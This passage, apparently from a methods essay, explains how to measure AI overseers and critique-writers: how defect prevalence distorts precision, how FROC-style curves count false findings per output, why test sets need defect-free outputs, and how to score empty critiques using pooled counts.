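| 1 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 (one in ten outputs) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The overseer is equally good in all three rows. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) therefore warns against comparing F-scores between datasets that differ in how common the target is.

Farrag calculated how the share of buggy programs affects the precision of AI code reviewers that explain and fix the bugs they report. If 30% of the submitted programs are buggy, 12.1% of the reviewers' rejections would be of correct code, and if 10% are buggy, 34.7% would be. The same error rates imply about 6% on a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct programs. Precision could therefore fall from 94% in the laboratory to 65% in use without any change in the reviewers.

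These calculations hold recall and false findings fixed, which may be wrong for people. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a *prevalence effect*, in which readers of medical images shift their threshold for reporting something when targets are rare, and so tend to report less and miss more. Most remedies that the researchers tried in the laboratory, mainly with baggage X-rays, failed, but a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help. A human overseer who finds 80% of defects when every output has one may therefore find a smaller share in ordinary work.

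### Counting false findings per output

Medical imaging uses a curve that does not divide by the number of findings. In a free-response study, a reader marks every suspicious place on an image, which may contain any number of lesions or none, and gives each mark a confidence score. The *free-response ROC curve*, or FROC curve, plots the share of lesions located against the average number of false marks per image as the confidence threshold changes. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, trace it to work by Bunch and colleagues in 1977.

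For critiques, the vertical axis is recall and the horizontal axis is false findings per output. The vertical axis ends at 1 and the horizontal axis has no upper limit, as *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* notes of the medical version. In the invented trial, A has one false finding and a recall of 0.60. B, when limited to six findings, also has one false finding but a recall of 0.80, because it finds one more of the listed defects.

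The number of false findings per output has two advantages over precision. It doesn't change with the frequency of defects, provided the overseer makes false findings at the same rate on flawed and sound outputs. It also converts directly into readers' time. If a reader needs 15 minutes to disprove a false finding and gets two per output, they lose half an hour per output.

The measure depends on the length of the outputs. Two false findings add proportionally less to the work of checking a 2,000-line program than to the work of checking a 20-line function. Evaluators who compare outputs of different lengths should also give a rate per page or per thousand lines.

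Outputs with many defects also count for more on the recall axis. If one analysis has 20 defects and ten others have one each, the first contributes two thirds of the defects. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* uses a variant in which the weights of the lesions in each patient add up to one, so every patient counts equally.

Evaluators commonly reduce the curve to one number in two ways. They can report recall at a fixed rate of false findings, which suits a team that knows how many it can check. Or they can average recall over several rates, as in *The potential of federated learning for self-configuring medical object detection*. With recalls of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 at half, one and two false findings per output, the average is 0.63.

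### Outputs without defects

Many benchmarks plant at least one defect in every output. Overseers who learn this expect to find something every time, and the evaluator never sees what they report on an output without defects. If most outputs in real use are sound, most false findings will come from sound outputs, which these benchmarks leave out.

Test sets therefore need defect-free outputs. They don't have to appear at their natural frequency, as long as the evaluator measures false findings separately on flawed and sound outputs. Suppose an overseer has a recall of 0.8 and makes one false finding per flawed output but only 0.4 per sound one. If one output in ten is flawed, with one defect each, the averages per output are:

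- true findings: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- false findings: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

Precision would be 0.08 ÷ 0.54, or 0.15. A test on flawed outputs alone would have given 0.44. If we had assumed that the overseer makes as many false findings on sound outputs as on flawed ones, we would have calculated 0.07.

Sound outputs also let evaluators draw the *alternative FROC curve*, which replaces false marks per image with the share of lesion-free images that have at least one false mark. For critiques, the equivalent is the share of sound outputs that receive at least one false finding. This measure is better when a single finding triggers an expensive step, such as delaying a release, but it treats an output with five false findings the same as one with a single false finding.

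Even after Farrag audited the labels of the test programs, further checks exposed defects in 79 programs marked as correct. With 10% of programs buggy, correcting those labels lowered the estimated share of rejections that were wrong from 59.2% to 34.7%. Evaluators should therefore check findings on supposedly sound outputs before counting them as false.

### Scoring an empty critique

With sound outputs in the test, an empty critique is sometimes the right answer, and the usual formulas can't score it.

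| Output | Critique | Precision | Recall | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One defect | empty | 0 ÷ 0, undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | empty | 0 ÷ 0, undefined | 0 ÷ 0, undefined | 0 |
| Sound | two false findings | 0 | 0 ÷ 0, undefined | 2 |

F1 is also undefined when both the reference list and the critique are empty, so evaluators need a rule for that case. Setting F1 to 1 there and averaging over all outputs rewards overseers who do nothing. If nine outputs in ten are sound, an overseer who never reports anything averages 0.90. The overseer who finds 80% of defects and makes one false finding per output averages about 0.05, because a single false finding on a sound output reduces its F1 to zero. Leaving sound outputs out of the average is no better, since it ignores false findings on them.

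It is safer to add up the counts over all outputs and calculate each measure once. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* describes a similar difficulty in object detection, where averaging image by image works poorly because each image contains only a few objects. With pooled counts, an empty critique of a flawed output adds that output's defects to the denominator of recall and leaves precision unchanged. An empty critique of a sound output changes neither ratio, but it lowers the average number of false findings. For an overseer who never reports anything, recall and the number of false findings are both 0. Precision should be left blank, because a value of 1 would make reporting nothing look like perfect accuracy.

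Two requirements in the court study had no defects, and the published table gives 0.00 for both precision and recall, with and without AI. On one of them, whether the debtor had agreed to the debt, unaided students wrongly rejected about 5% of the cases and assisted students about 2%. This difference appears in the rate of false rejections but not in precision or recall.
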